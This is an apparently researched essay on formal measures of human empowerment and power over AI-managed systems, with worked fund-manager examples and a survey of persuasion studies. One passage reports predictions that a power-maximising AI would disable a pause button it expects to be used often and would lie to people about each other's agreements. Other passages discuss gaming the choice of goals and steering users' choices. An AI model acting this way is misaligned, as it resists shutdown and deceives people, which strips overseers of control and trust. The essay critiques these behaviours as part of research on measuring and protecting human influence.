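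For example, a manager might fund project 1 on either of the first two instructions and obey the other two. If the four instructions are equally likely, project 1 gets the money half the time and projects 3 and 4 a quarter of the time each, which gives 1.5 bits. The first two instructions have d = 1 because their result has probability 1/2, and the last two have d = 2 because their results each have probability 1/4. Multiplying the first two instructions' probabilities by 2 and the last two by 4, then rescaling, changes them from 1/4 each to 1/6, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/3. All three results are now equally likely, so the information rises to its maximum of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

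The algorithm is quick with four instructions, but it slows down as the number of sequences grows because every round requires a calculation for each one. Salge and colleagues describe several ways to save time. One is to keep only the short sequences that contribute most, then build longer ones from where those end. Another is to estimate the results of each action from random samples, but this was still too slow for robots to do while moving.

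Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015), in *Efficient Empowerment*, avoided most of the sampling by assuming that results follow a bell curve around a value predicted by a neural network, which let them replace the slowest step with a formula. In their test on a simulated pendulum, empowerment was highest when the pendulum stood upright and still, from where it can easily fall either way.

An agent's empowerment can be infinite in a model with continuous quantities such as angles. An agent that could set an angle and read it back with perfect precision could store unlimited information in the decimal places. Noise prevents this in real machines, but in a model the researcher has to decide how much noise to include. Takahashi and Hayashi therefore ask researchers to state the horizon, resolution and noise with every figure. They recommend exact calculation for small discrete systems and lower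 bounds for larger ones.

A lower bound on empowerment is hard to interpret when monitoring human influence. If the estimate falls from 5 bits to 3, people may have lost control, or the estimator may have become worse at detecting the control they have.

### Assistants that try to empower people

An assistant that maximises a person's empowerment doesn't have to guess what the person wants and risk being wrong. It tries to give the person's actions as much influence as possible and lets the person decide how to use that influence.

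Ruiz-Serra and colleagues trace how this idea developed. In *Empowerment as Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (2017), Salge and Polani proposed replacing Isaac Asimov's fictional laws with three rules of thumb based on empowerment, including one to keep the human's empowerment high. Du and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, added human empowerment to the reward of an AI assistant. As a substitute for channel capacity, they used the diversity of the final states the human could reach, which takes less computation. Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, made the approach practical for larger problems by training the assistant's model to identify which future states tend to follow from a person's actions.

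*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies empowerment to large language models. Its method, Empower, trains a model to maximise a programmer's effective empowerment. The training relies on reasoning about which of the assistant's actions would let people complete more tasks more quickly. It needs no human feedback or information about what the programmer is trying to build.

Programming is a favourable setting for this. If an assistant fills in routine code and then stops where the programmer has a real decision to make, each thing the programmer types will have more effect on the finished program. The paper presents Empower as a proof of concept. Success in programming would show that a model can learn to help without knowing the goal when most of what the programmer can influence matters to them. A programmer can also discard bad suggestions, which people often can't do with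 decisions by a government or a bank. And when several people are involved, an assistant that empowers one of them may disempower another.

### Estimating the empowerment of language models

Song and colleagues measure the empowerment of the AI agents themselves. They want to assess what an agent can do without writing a separate test for every task, and they hope empowerment will reveal abilities that such tests miss.

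Text makes this hard because different strings can describe the same state. A program that counts distinct strings would treat "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as two states. Song and colleagues' method, EELMA, first converts each text into a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then trains neural networks to pick out the observation that actually came later in a run from among observations taken from other runs. The networks produce two scores, one using only the agent's current observation and one also using its action. If knowing the action makes the later observation much easier to pick out, the action carried a lot of information. The estimate is the average difference between the two scores.

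They tested EELMA on two games small enough that they could calculate the right answer directly. In one, an agent running on GPT-4o-mini moved around a 5-by-5 grid. When fixed boxes enclosed it, it could only go back and forth between two squares, and its effective empowerment was very low. Its effective empowerment was higher when there was a way out, and highest when it could push the boxes. In the other game, an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move disks between three rods without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With four disks, the puzzle has 81 positions.

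Song and colleagues used 800 recorded runs. The rank correlation between EELMA's estimates and the correct values was between 0.80 and 0.94, where 1 means that both rank the states in the same order. The estimates also stayed accurate when another model reworded the descriptions, while direct counting became much less accurate. When the researchers added boxes or disks, effective empowerment fell relative to its theoretical maximum, and so did the agents' average reward.

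This is good evidence that the method can recover effective empowerment in small games. Song and colleagues also report that empowerment correlates strongly with performance in realistic web-browsing and tool-use tasks. But nobody can calculate the true effective empowerment for a whole website, so they have to check the estimates there against task scores instead. The estimator can also be biased when it has too few examples to compare.

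An AI agent's empowerment score doesn't directly measure human influence, because the obedient manager and the fixed manager might be equally capable agents. Measuring the human's influence would require replacing the agent's actions with the human's instructions in the calculation, and collecting many rounds of instructions from people who don't always ask for the same thing.

### Influence over things that don't matter

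Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an example in which maximising empowerment leaves a person unable to do anything they want. A human stands in a hub with doors to four rooms, and their goal is to enter one particular room. There is also a board with seven switches, none of which affects the rooms. A robot decides which of these the human can use:

- If it *enables the board*, the human can flip one switch per step, but all the doors stay shut.
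- If it *assists*, the human can walk into any room and then stays there, but the switches are stuck.

At each step with the board enabled, the human can flip any of the seven switches or wait. Eight choices at each of three steps allow 8³ = 512 different histories, and log₂ 512 is 9 bits. The human's chance of reaching the room they want is zero, whichever room it is.

With assistance, the human can enter any of four rooms on the first, second or third step, or wait throughout, which gives 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 histories. Empowerment is log₂ 13, or about 3.70 bits, and the human is certain to reach the room they want. A robot that maximised the human's empowerment would therefore shut the doors and enable the board.

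These figures count whole histories, but the original definition, which counts only final positions, gives the same ranking. After three steps, the human can have flipped zero, one, two or three of the switches, which gives 1 + 7 + 21 + 35 = 64 final positions, or 6 bits. With assistance, they can be in one of four rooms or still in the hub, which gives log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits.

The example also doesn't depend on having many switches. With four rooms, five switches are enough for the board to give more empowerment than the rooms over any number of steps, and the gap grows without limit with more switches or time. A person with four possible goals needs at most 2 bits to convey which one they are pursuing. A robot that maximises empowerment will keep adding capacity beyond that, even though the extra capacity is useless to the person.

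The fixed manager could exploit this too. Suppose it lets the owner set ten yes-or-no options for the layout of the annual report, but still funds project 1 every year. If the owner can see the report, they have 10 bits of empowerment, five times as much as under the obedient manager with a standard report.

Researchers had recognised milder versions of the problem. Klyubin and colleagues remarked that an animal living in total darkness would keep its eyes if it could produce a flash and see it, whether or not the flash was useful. Salge and colleagues warned that an agent that maximises empowerment won't seek out a goal that lies in a state with few options. Both remarks are about an agent's own behaviour, but the consequences are worse when a robot maximises somebody else's empowerment, because that person can't overrule the robot and open the doors.

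There is a theoretical argument on the other side. Song and colleagues cite a result from Myers and colleagues that empowerment sets a minimum on an agent's average reward if rewards are spread uniformly across states. If the human might want any combination of location and switch positions, the board is the better option, because the human can reach 64 of the 5 × 2⁷ = 640 combinations with it but only five with assistance.

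So the disagreement is about what people are likely to want. Defenders of empowerment have to claim that, on the whole, people might have reason to choose between the states they can tell apart. This is plausible for a robot in a simple maze, where each square is as good a destination as any other. It is much less plausible for modern software, which can easily offer endless settings.

A defender of empowerment could also suggest a narrower sensor that records only which room the human ends up in. The board then scores zero and assistance scores 2.32 bits, so the robot opens the doors. This works only because the designer has told the robot that rooms matter and switches don't, and empowerment was attractive because it seemed to make that unnecessary. Still, listing the relevant outcomes may be easier than listing goals with probabilities.

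A narrower sensor also leaves the scrambled manager with a full score, since projects are exactly what the owner cares about. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues mention a practical case from Reddy and colleagues (2022), who studied interfaces that learn to interpret a user's commands. Randomly swapping what the keys on a keyboard do makes it much harder to use, but each key press still carries just as much information about what happens next. To address this, Reddy and colleagues also rewarded the interface when the user's commands depended clearly on the situation, assuming that people give more erratic commands when the controls make no sense to them.

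That could catch a scrambled keyboard, because the user sees the wrong letter at once, but it might not catch the scrambled manager if the owner sees only a yearly return and so keeps sending clear instructions.

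## Power as the ability to attain goals

The owner of a fund with a scrambled manager never gets the project they want, yet empowerment gives that owner a perfect score. Detecting this problem requires measuring whether people who pursue a goal reach it. Heitzig and Potham propose such a measure, inspired by Amartya Sen's capability approach to welfare, which judges how well people are doing by what they are able to do and be.

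We list goals a person might have and, for each one, estimate the chance that the person would reach it if they tried. We then combine these chances into one number, measured in bits.

### Goals and capabilities

In this measure, a goal is the set of states that would satisfy someone who had it. The goal "project 3 gets the money" contains every state in which project 3 has the money, whatever else is true. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out, a goal can also concern how an outcome is reached, such as without ever entering a certain room, if each state includes a record of what happened before it.

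A state of the world either meets a goal or doesn't, so how badly a person wants the goal doesn't affect the measure. Theories that add up people's welfare are vulnerable to "utility monsters", imaginary people who gain so much from everything that they outweigh everybody else. This measure avoids the problem because nobody's chance of reaching a goal can exceed 100%.

A person's *capability* for a goal is the probability that they would reach it if they pursued it, reduced for delay. We can calculate it one step at a time:

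- If the current state meets the goal, the capability is 1.
- If events have come to an end without meeting the goal, it is 0.
- Otherwise, it is the average capability in the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities and multiplied by a discount factor γ.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and a person has a 50% chance of reaching a goal in exactly two steps, and otherwise never reaches it. Their capability for that goal is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.41.

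The probabilities come from a model of how the person would behave if they had the goal, including any mistakes they would make. In Heitzig and Potham's example, a person sometimes acts out of habit or follows a social norm. Otherwise, they favour actions that seem likely to work but occasionally pick a worse one. They may also be wrong about what other people will do.

Six axioms support this definition but don't fully determine it. They require, for instance, that a capability is zero only if the person has no chance of reaching the goal, and that it rises when the prospects at the next step improve. They imply that we must transform the capabilities in the possible next states, average them and transform the result, but many transformations satisfy the axioms. Heitzig and Potham choose the simplest option, multiplying the plain average by γ, and acknowledge that this choice is pragmatic.

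### Adding up the goals

To get a person's *individual power*, we raise each capability to a power ζ (the Greek letter zeta), add up the results and take the logarithm:

Individual power = log₂ (C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + … + C_N^ζ)

Here C₁ to C_N are the person's capabilities for the N goals on the list. Someone who is certain to reach whichever of k goals they choose has log₂ k bits.

The axioms do more work here than they did for capability:

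| Requirement | What it forces |
|---|---|
| The names of the goals don't matter, a higher capability always means more power, a goal that is equally attainable in two situations doesn't affect which ranks higher, and adding an unreachable goal changes nothing | A sum with one term for each goal |
| Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power | Terms that grow faster and faster as capability rises |
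| Discounting every capability by the same factor doesn't change any ranking | Terms of the form C^ζ, with ζ above 1 |
| If two situations have nothing to do with each other, a person's power in both together is the sum of their power in each | The logarithm |

The requirement about moving capability is the most debatable. Heitzig and Potham defend it by comparing a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses. If each toss has its own two possible outcomes, the person choosing between tosses has a capability of 0.5 for each of four goals. With ζ = 2, the certain choice gives log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power and the choice between tosses gives log₂ (4 × 0.25) = 0 bits. It seems right that the person with the certain choice has more power.

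But under the same requirement, some odd trades count as gains in power. If a person's capabilities for two goals change from 0.5 each to 0.9 and 0.1, the sum of squares rises from 0.50 to 0.82. By this measure they have gained power, even if the goal they actually have is the one for which their capability fell to 0.1.

The axioms leave the exact value of ζ open. Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2 because it makes the scale symmetric. A person with complete control over k outcomes then scores log₂ k. If chance picks one of the k outcomes whatever the person does, each capability is 1/k and the score is −log₂ k.

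### Individual power for the five managers

For the fund, the goals are "project 1 gets the money" and the same for projects 2, 3 and 4. We use ζ = 2 and no discounting, since the example lasts only one round.

| Manager | Human holdings | Capabilities for projects 1 to 4 | Individual power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | 90% | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 bits |
| Fixed | 90% | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 bits |
| Noisy | 90% | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.97 bits |
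| Scrambled, owner unaware of the shift | 90% | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Minus infinity |
| Scrambled, owner aware of the shift | 90% | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 bits |
| Anticipating | 90% | 1, 1, 1, 1 if its choice follows the owner's wishes | 2 bits |

The noisy manager's score is log₂ (4 × 0.49) = log₂ 1.96. The anticipating manager doesn't really fit Heitzig and Potham's assumption that the AI neither knows nor guesses the person's actual goal. If we hold the anticipating manager's conclusion about the owner constant, it scores 0, like the fixed manager.

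A manager that picked projects at random would score −2 bits, so an owner who doesn't know about the shift would again do better with random picks. But the infinity itself means little, because it disappears if the owner occasionally makes mistakes. Suppose the owner sends the intended instruction 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. Under the scrambled manager, one of these mistakes gets them what they want, so each capability is 0.01 and the score is −11.3 bits.

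Heitzig and Potham also normally require every state, including the present one, to meet some goal on the list. We could satisfy this by adding the goal "the money is still in the bank", which is already true before the manager acts. The scores would then be 0 bits for the scrambled manager, 1 for the fixed one, 1.57 for the noisy one and 2.32 for the obedient one. The ranking is the same, but the scrambled manager stands out much less.

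### A remote control without labels

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, describes a hypothetical AI that hands you a remote control for the universe but doesn't explain the buttons. You wouldn't be very powerful, so the post warns against assuming that formal measures such as POWER are good targets for an AI to maximise.

Suppose the remote has 1,024 buttons, each of which brings about a different outcome, and you can press only one. Your empowerment is log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. If you have to press at random, your capability for each outcome is 1/1,024, and your individual power with ζ = 2 is −10 bits. If someone adds correct labels, your individual power rises to 10 bits, although the buttons still do the same things.

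If you could press as many buttons as you liked and undo the results, you would gradually learn what they do, so their labels matter most when mistakes are permanent.

A commenter on the post makes a similar comparison between a piano and software that edits sound waves directly. The software can produce any sound, but it doesn't empower a musician the way a piano does. Although the software would score higher on a count of possible sounds, a musician's individual power could be higher with the piano, because a musician who has a tune in mind is much more likely to succeed in producing it there.

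An AI that maximised individual power would have a reason to label the buttons. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, the AI assumes that people plan for the worst thing the AI has not promised to avoid. Such a person can make little use of a button until the AI commits to what the button does. The paper makes this assumption to give the AI a reason to commit, not because people are really so cautious.

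Heitzig and Potham suggest that if there are fewer buttons than goals, the AI could sort the goals into groups and label each button with the behaviour that best serves one group.

### Many people, over time and under uncertainty

To combine the power of several people, Heitzig and Potham use

P = −log₂ (2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + …)

where I₁, I₂ and so on are the people's individual power, and ξ (xi) is a positive number that sets how much inequality matters. People with little power contribute most to the sum, and the minus sign in front means that a larger sum gives a lower score.

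With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each give P = −log₂ (1/4 + 1/4) = 1. If one has 4 bits and the other has none, P = −log₂ (1/16 + 1), or about −0.09, even though the total is still 4 bits.

The formula follows from the axioms, but two of them are strong assumptions about fairness. One requires that adding a person with unlimited power leave P unchanged. The other requires that P rise whenever power moves from a stronger person to a weaker one, as long as the weaker person doesn't overtake the stronger one.

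The result is a very strong aversion to inequality. Suppose two people have 1 bit each, enough for one yes-or-no choice. If one of them loses that bit, no gain to the other can make up for it when ξ = 1. When ξ = 2, even unlimited gains to three other people who had 1 bit each would not be enough, and when ξ = 10, the same is true for 1,023 other people.

The aversion is weaker among people who have many options. With ξ = 1, the AI can take one option from a person who has many if it gives two more to someone with equally many, or five more to someone with twice as many.

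Heitzig and Potham accept that these requirements may seem extreme, and defend them with the idea that everyone has some minimal rights. The requirements are a reasonable precaution if the main danger is that AI leaves most people with no say, but they are harder to accept as a general rule. When ξ = 1, raising one person from 0 bits to 1 improves the sum as much as giving unlimited power to four people who had 3 bits each.

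Under the formula, doubling the number of people also lowers P by one bit if everyone has the same individual power, so P is a poor way to compare two countries, or the same country in different centuries. Heitzig and Potham expect problems with population ethics when their approach covers very large groups, as well as disputes about who counts as human.

Heitzig and Potham combine P over time with a similar formula that gives less weight to later moments and penalises periods when P is low. They then do the same for uncertainty. If all the parameters are 1, a plan that is certain to score 2 bits is worth 2, but a coin toss between 0 and 4 bits is worth 0.91. The axioms for time and uncertainty would also have allowed a neutral average or a preference for peaks and gambles. They chose to penalise low points because they want the AI to keep human power steady and predictable.

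### How an AI that maximised human power might behave

Heitzig and Potham want an AI to use this score as its objective. Because any formula will miss some aspects of power, they want the AI to choose higher-scoring actions more often, but not to always pursue the highest score. They work out some of its likely behaviour in small mathematical models and suggest the rest informally.

An AI that maximised people's power in this sense would keep its menus short enough for them to use, whereas one that maximised empowerment would offer as many options as possible. Suppose a person is about 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as each other option. On a menu of 5, they pick correctly 83% of the time and have 1.80 bits of individual power. On a menu of 19, the length that maximises power, they pick correctly 53% of the time and have 2.40 bits. On a menu of 100, the figures are 17% and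 1.51 bits.

The best menu length is roughly 19/(ζ − 1), so it grows without limit as ζ approaches 1. An AI therefore offers shorter menus only because the designer decided that reliable options should count for more than unreliable ones.

The AI would also sometimes ask for confirmation. In one model, a person wants either A or B but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, both when ordering and when confirming. If a confirmation doesn't match the order, the two start again. With a discount factor of 0.99, the person's capability is 0.891 if the AI obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation and 0.958 if it asks for two, so it asks once and then obeys. The AI would also make binding promises about how it will respond to instructions, because people can plan better when they know what it will do.

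*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* reports a small experiment with this kind of objective. In a simulated grid, a locked door separated a person from the square they wanted to reach. The AI didn't know which square that was, so its objective counted every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the AI learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. An AI with this objective can therefore learn to help someone without knowing their goal, at least in a tiny world with one person.

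Other predictions are less reassuring. The AI would usually let people pause it but prevent them from destroying it, because destruction would permanently remove the help it gives. In one calculation, a person has 100 bits of power with the AI's help and 90 without it. The AI leaves the pause button working if it expects the person to use it in fewer than about 1 in 11 steps, and otherwise disables it.

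This is a serious weakness. People are likely to pause an AI often when something is wrong with it, which is when this AI has the strongest reason to disable the button. It also judges its own usefulness, so an AI that overestimates how useful it is would be harder to stop.

The AI might also mislead people about each other. For example, a group of fishermen might limit their catch only if each believes the others will too. If they distrust one another, the fish disappear and everyone loses options. An AI could increase their measured power by falsely telling each of them that the others had agreed. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the AI when people's beliefs about each other differ from its predictions, which would encourage it to share what it knows.

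They argue that such behaviour may not be undesirable, since the AI would behave this way only if doing so increased human power overall. That defence works only if the formula, the AI's model of people and its predictions are all correct. They also propose having the AI assume that it may break down or become corrupted, which would give it a reason to keep people from depending on it too much.

### How much events reveal about people's goals

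Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect individual power to empowerment through a third quantity, *goal revelation*, which is how much an observer learns, on average, about which goal a person was pursuing by watching what happens. Suppose the observer initially thinks the fund's owner is equally likely to want any of the four projects. Under the obedient manager, an observer who sees project 3 get the money learns that the owner wanted project 3, so goal revelation is 2 bits. Under the fixed manager, goal revelation is zero because the observer learns nothing about what the owner wanted.

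Their main theorem puts goal revelation between two limits:

floor from individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ empowerment

The upper limit holds because the AI doesn't know the goal, so the goal can affect events only through what the person does. Events therefore can't carry more information about the goal than the person's actions can convey to them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a generous version of empowerment that counts whole histories and lets the person react to events as they happen.

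To derive the floor, suppose the observer guesses the goal from the result. If project 3 gets the money, they guess that the owner wanted project 3. This guess is right whenever the owner succeeds, so the observer will usually be right about an owner who usually succeeds. *Fano's inequality*, a standard result in information theory, limits how much uncertainty about the goal can remain if the observer guesses correctly at a given rate.

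Let c be 2 raised to the individual power, divided by the number of goals N. With ζ = 1, c is simply the average capability. If c is at least 1/N, the floor is

log₂ N − H(c) − (1 − c) × log₂ (N − 1)

where H(c) is the entropy of a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability c. If c is lower, the floor is zero.

For the noisy manager, c is 0.7 when ζ = 1, so the floor is 2 − 0.88 − 0.48 = 0.64 bits. Goal revelation and empowerment are also 0.64 bits. The floor equals goal revelation because the noisy manager spreads its errors evenly over the other projects, which leaves the observer with as much uncertainty as Fano's inequality allows. With ζ = 2, the floor falls to 0.19 bits, even though the manager behaves the same way.

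| Manager | Individual power (ζ = 1) | Floor | Goal revelation | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Fixed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy | 1.49 bits | 0.64 bits | 0.64 bits | 0.64 bits |
| Scrambled, owner unaware | Minus infinity | 0 | 2 bits | 2 bits |

The anticipating manager is missing because it responds to the owner's goal directly, which the theorem rules out.

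High individual power guarantees high goal revelation, but the scrambled manager example shows that high goal revelation doesn't guarantee high individual power. An observer who knows about the shift can see which project got the money and tell exactly what the owner wanted, yet the owner never gets it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that, in general, if an interface swaps which goal leads to which result, goal revelation stays the same, however badly the swap affects people's chances of attaining their goals.

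The smallest example has two goals. A working interface has a 90% chance of delivering the goal the person pursues, and otherwise fails in a way that reveals nothing about that goal. A swapped interface delivers the other goal instead. Both have 0.9 bits of goal revelation, but the person succeeds 90% of the time with the working interface and never with the swapped one. Similarly, a spiteful manager that picks at random among the three projects the owner didn't ask for would reveal 0.42 bits. A strong statistical link between what people want and what happens is therefore not enough to show that they are in control.

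High empowerment doesn't guarantee goal revelation either, as the board of switches that can't open any doors showed.

Goal revelation can be incomplete for two reasons. People with different goals may do the same thing, or they may do different things that lead to the same result. If the owner sends instruction 3 whether they want project 3 or project 4, the result can't reveal which they wanted, even with the obedient manager. If the owner sends four different instructions to the fixed manager, the result doesn't reveal the owner's goal because the manager produces the same one each time.

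### How often the measures agree

Special cases such as a scrambled interface may be rare, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in random environments. They generated 1,000 environments with 50 states each. In each state, a person could take one of eight actions, which led to five possible outcomes with randomly generated probabilities. Each outcome was a possible goal, and the simulated person always took the action most likely to achieve it. The researchers used ζ = 1 and no discounting.

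The floor, goal revelation and empowerment came in the predicted order in every state. On average, the floor was 0.27 bits, goal revelation was 0.50 bits and empowerment was 0.59 bits. An observer would have needed 2.32 bits to identify the goal for certain. Goal revelation fell short of that mostly because of chance in the outcomes, and only 0.14 bits of the shortfall came from different goals leading to the same action.

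The researchers then checked whether the same state out of the 50 in each environment scored highest on different measures. The top state was the same for empowerment and goal revelation in 57.8% of environments, and for goal revelation and the floor in 41.8%. The floor rises with individual power, so the state with the highest floor normally also has the highest individual power.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues understate the agreement by comparing these figures to a coin flip. Two unrelated measures would agree on the best of 50 states only 2% of the time. The measures were also close when they picked different states. On average, the state with the highest floor ranked at the 96th percentile for goal revelation.

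But the simulation's conditions were favorable. All the outcomes mattered to the person, so useless influence could not raise any measure's score, and nothing was scrambled. Agreement also fell as the number of actions and outcomes grew. Real institutions have far more of both, so using empowerment as a substitute for individual power would probably lead to more errors there.

### Who chooses the goals and the model of people

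Individual power is calculated by adding up goals, so it depends on how finely we divide them. Suppose we add seven goals to the fund's list that only project 1 would satisfy, such as "the money goes to a project in the north" if project 1 is the only northern one. The fixed manager's score rises from 0 to 3 bits and the obedient manager's from 2 to 3.46. Neither manager has changed, but the gap between them shrinks from 2 bits to 0.46.

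Heitzig and Potham recognise that a badly chosen or manipulated list of goals could distort the score. One of their alternatives is to make every possible state a goal, so that nobody has to write a list. But someone still has to decide how different two situations must be to count as separate states, which brings back the problem of near-duplicates.

They also suggest weighting goals by how likely the person is to have them, and updating the weights as the AI learns. This would stop far-fetched goals from dominating the score. But if the AI became certain that the owner wanted project 1, the other goals would have no weight, and the fixed manager would score as well as the obedient one even though it leaves the owner with no alternatives. To protect people's ability to change their minds, the measure must therefore give some weight to goals they don't currently have.

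The model of human behaviour matters at least as much as the list. The scrambled manager scores either 2 bits or minus infinity, depending on whether the model assumes the owner knows about the shift. Like the second version of POWER, the measure needs predictions about goals people don't currently have. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that their floor strictly applies to the modelled person, and to the real person only as far as the model is accurate.

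In Heitzig and Potham's design, the AI computes the score from its own model. They warn that this could lead to "wishful thinking", in which the AI forms a convenient but inaccurate picture of people or their goals. An AI that overestimated how well people understood it could conclude that they had plenty of power and needed no explanations. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues likewise say that an AI maximising individual power could game the choice of goals.

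If the measure is used for monitoring, an outside body could fix the list and the model in advance, publish them and test the model's predictions on real people. People would still disagree about what belongs on the list, but they could see how much the score depended on what was included. An AI that uses the measure as its objective has to apply it in situations nobody foresaw, so an outside body can't check every prediction beforehand.

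## Choices that an AI shapes or anticipates

Most of the measures so far assume that a person wants something, acts on it, and gets a response. An AI system that knows people well can interfere with this sequence by responding to what a person wants before they ask, as the anticipating manager does, or by changing what they ask for.

### Getting what you want without asking

With the anticipating manager, the owner's wish carries 2 bits of information about which project gets funded, but the owner's instruction carries none. Whether the owner is in control therefore depends on whether control requires people to affect outcomes through their actions.

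Amartya Sen thought a person could control an outcome without making the choice themselves. *Capability and Freedom* (Pettit 2001) traces this view to Sen's theorem about liberty, which shows that no rule for combining people's preferences can handle every possible set of preferences, respect unanimous ones, and still make at least two people decisive over something in their own personal sphere. Other theorists then debated what "decisive" should mean. On a narrow reading, which Pettit calls decisive choice, you are decisive between A and B if you can choose between them. On a broader reading, which he calls decisive preference, it is enough that what you *would* have chosen settles the matter.

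Sen defends the broader reading with the case of an unconscious patient. The doctors withhold a treatment that they think would make recovery more likely, because the patient would not have wanted it. The patient can't choose anything, but Sen believes the doctors are serving the patient's liberty. He writes that "to see liberty exclusively in terms of who is exercising control is inadequate", where "control" means control by direct choice.

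Several critics, including Robert Nozick, thought Sen's theorem rested on a misleading picture of liberty. In *Liberty, Preference, and Choice*, Sugden (1985) argues that Sen's defence against this charge fails.

If a measure of influence counted only people's acts, an AI that reliably did what its owner wanted without being told would look like a loss of human influence. The philosopher G. A. Cohen similarly complained that Sen's capability approach had an "athletic" image of people, in which they do well only through constant choice and effort. Pettit replies that decisive preference avoids this problem, because other people can carry out what a person prefers.

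### Power and luck

Brian Barry would say that this owner is lucky, not powerful. As Lukes and Haglund quote him, he measures luck by the probability that you succeed without trying, and decisiveness by how much trying raises that probability. The more opposition you can overcome, the more power you have.

To apply these definitions to the fund, we need to know what happens if the owner sends no instruction. We assume the obedient, noisy and scrambled managers then pick a project at random. The table averages over the four projects the owner might want, and we also assume the owner doesn't know about the scrambled manager's shift.

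| Manager | Luck | Chance of success if the owner tries | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Fixed | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Noisy | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Scrambled | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Anticipating | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An owner whose manager anticipates their choices has as much luck as possible and no decisiveness. Lukes and Haglund illustrate the risk of this position with the Taliban, whose luck lasted only while their interests were compatible enough with those of the United States.

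However, Barry's two numbers don't distinguish all the cases. An owner who happens to want project 1 gets it from the fixed manager without trying, so for that owner the fixed manager scores 1 for luck and 0 for decisiveness, the same as the anticipating manager.

### If the owner or the manager changes

Goldman requires that the outcome change if the owner wants something else, and only the anticipating manager meets this condition. Sen requires the same. If getting what you want were enough for freedom, a prisoner could become free just by learning to like prison.

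If the manager stops caring what the owner wants, an owner who relied on the manager to anticipate their wishes loses everything, as Barry's account would lead us to expect. But an owner who gives instructions isn't necessarily safer, because a manager that obeys only out of goodwill could stop obeying too.

Under Sen's account, someone whose preferences count only while a powerful person favours them could gain freedom by learning to flatter that person. Pettit therefore adds the condition that their preferences must stay decisive even if others withdraw their favour. He accepts that this condition can be met to different degrees, depending on how hard it is for others to impose their will.

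An owner can meet this condition without giving constant instructions. Pettit describes *virtual control*, in which a person leaves an arrangement alone while it gives them what they want, but would change it if it stopped. His later chapter *Freedom in the Spirit of Sen* treats the distinction between active and virtual control as independent of the distinction between direct and indirect freedom.

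For example, suppose the fund runs for ten years, and after five the anticipating manager starts funding only projects the owner doesn't want. If the owner can't replace the manager, they get the right project in five years. If they see each year's result and can hire an obedient manager for the next year, they get the right project in nine.

Sen argues that a manager who anticipates an owner's choices can be a source of freedom for the owner. His argument is strongest when the owner can check the results and replace the manager.

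### When the AI settles the choice

An AI can also determine what a person chooses while leaving their choice fully effective. Suppose the fund's manager obeys the owner, but an AI adviser talks to the owner before each instruction. The owner always ends up asking for project 1, whatever they wanted beforehand.

The owner still has 2 bits of empowerment, a POWER of 0.80, and an M of 1 over project 3. All three calculations vary the instruction while holding the manager's policy constant, and a request for project 3 would have worked. They leave out why the owner never makes that request. Empowerment excludes the adviser's effect most completely, because its definition lets the agent pick any sequence of actions.

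Heitzig and Potham's individual power could detect the problem, but only if its model of the owner included what the adviser does to them.

A match between wishes and results doesn't show that the owner has influence either. Suppose a manager picks a project at random and then persuades the owner to want it. The owner's wish and the funded project always match, so they share 2 bits of information, just as they do when the manager anticipates the owner's wish. But here the manager's choice of project determines the wish, rather than the other way around.

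Political theorists were familiar with this kind of influence before AI. Lukes and Haglund argue that powerful groups can use ideology and access to the media to encourage beliefs that serve those groups and harm the people who hold them. An AI adviser could do something similar in its conversations with individual users.

### How well AI persuades people

No known AI can talk everyone into project 1, but current systems persuade people in writing better than skilled humans do. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people recruited online.

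In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers randomly assigned each person an AI or a human persuader and didn't tell them which they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

The AI persuaders moved people's ratings by about 13 points compared with the control group. Ordinary members of the public moved them by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The debaters then practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their past conversations, but they still moved ratings by 4.1 points less than the AI did.

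The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI's messages to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

The total number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People were also poor at detecting false information, as the share of inaccurate claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

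In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, fundraisers from a professional firm raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21 pence. Every participant could have kept the whole pound, so a measure that varies their choice would show them having complete control over the money, even though the AI changed where about a fifth of it went.

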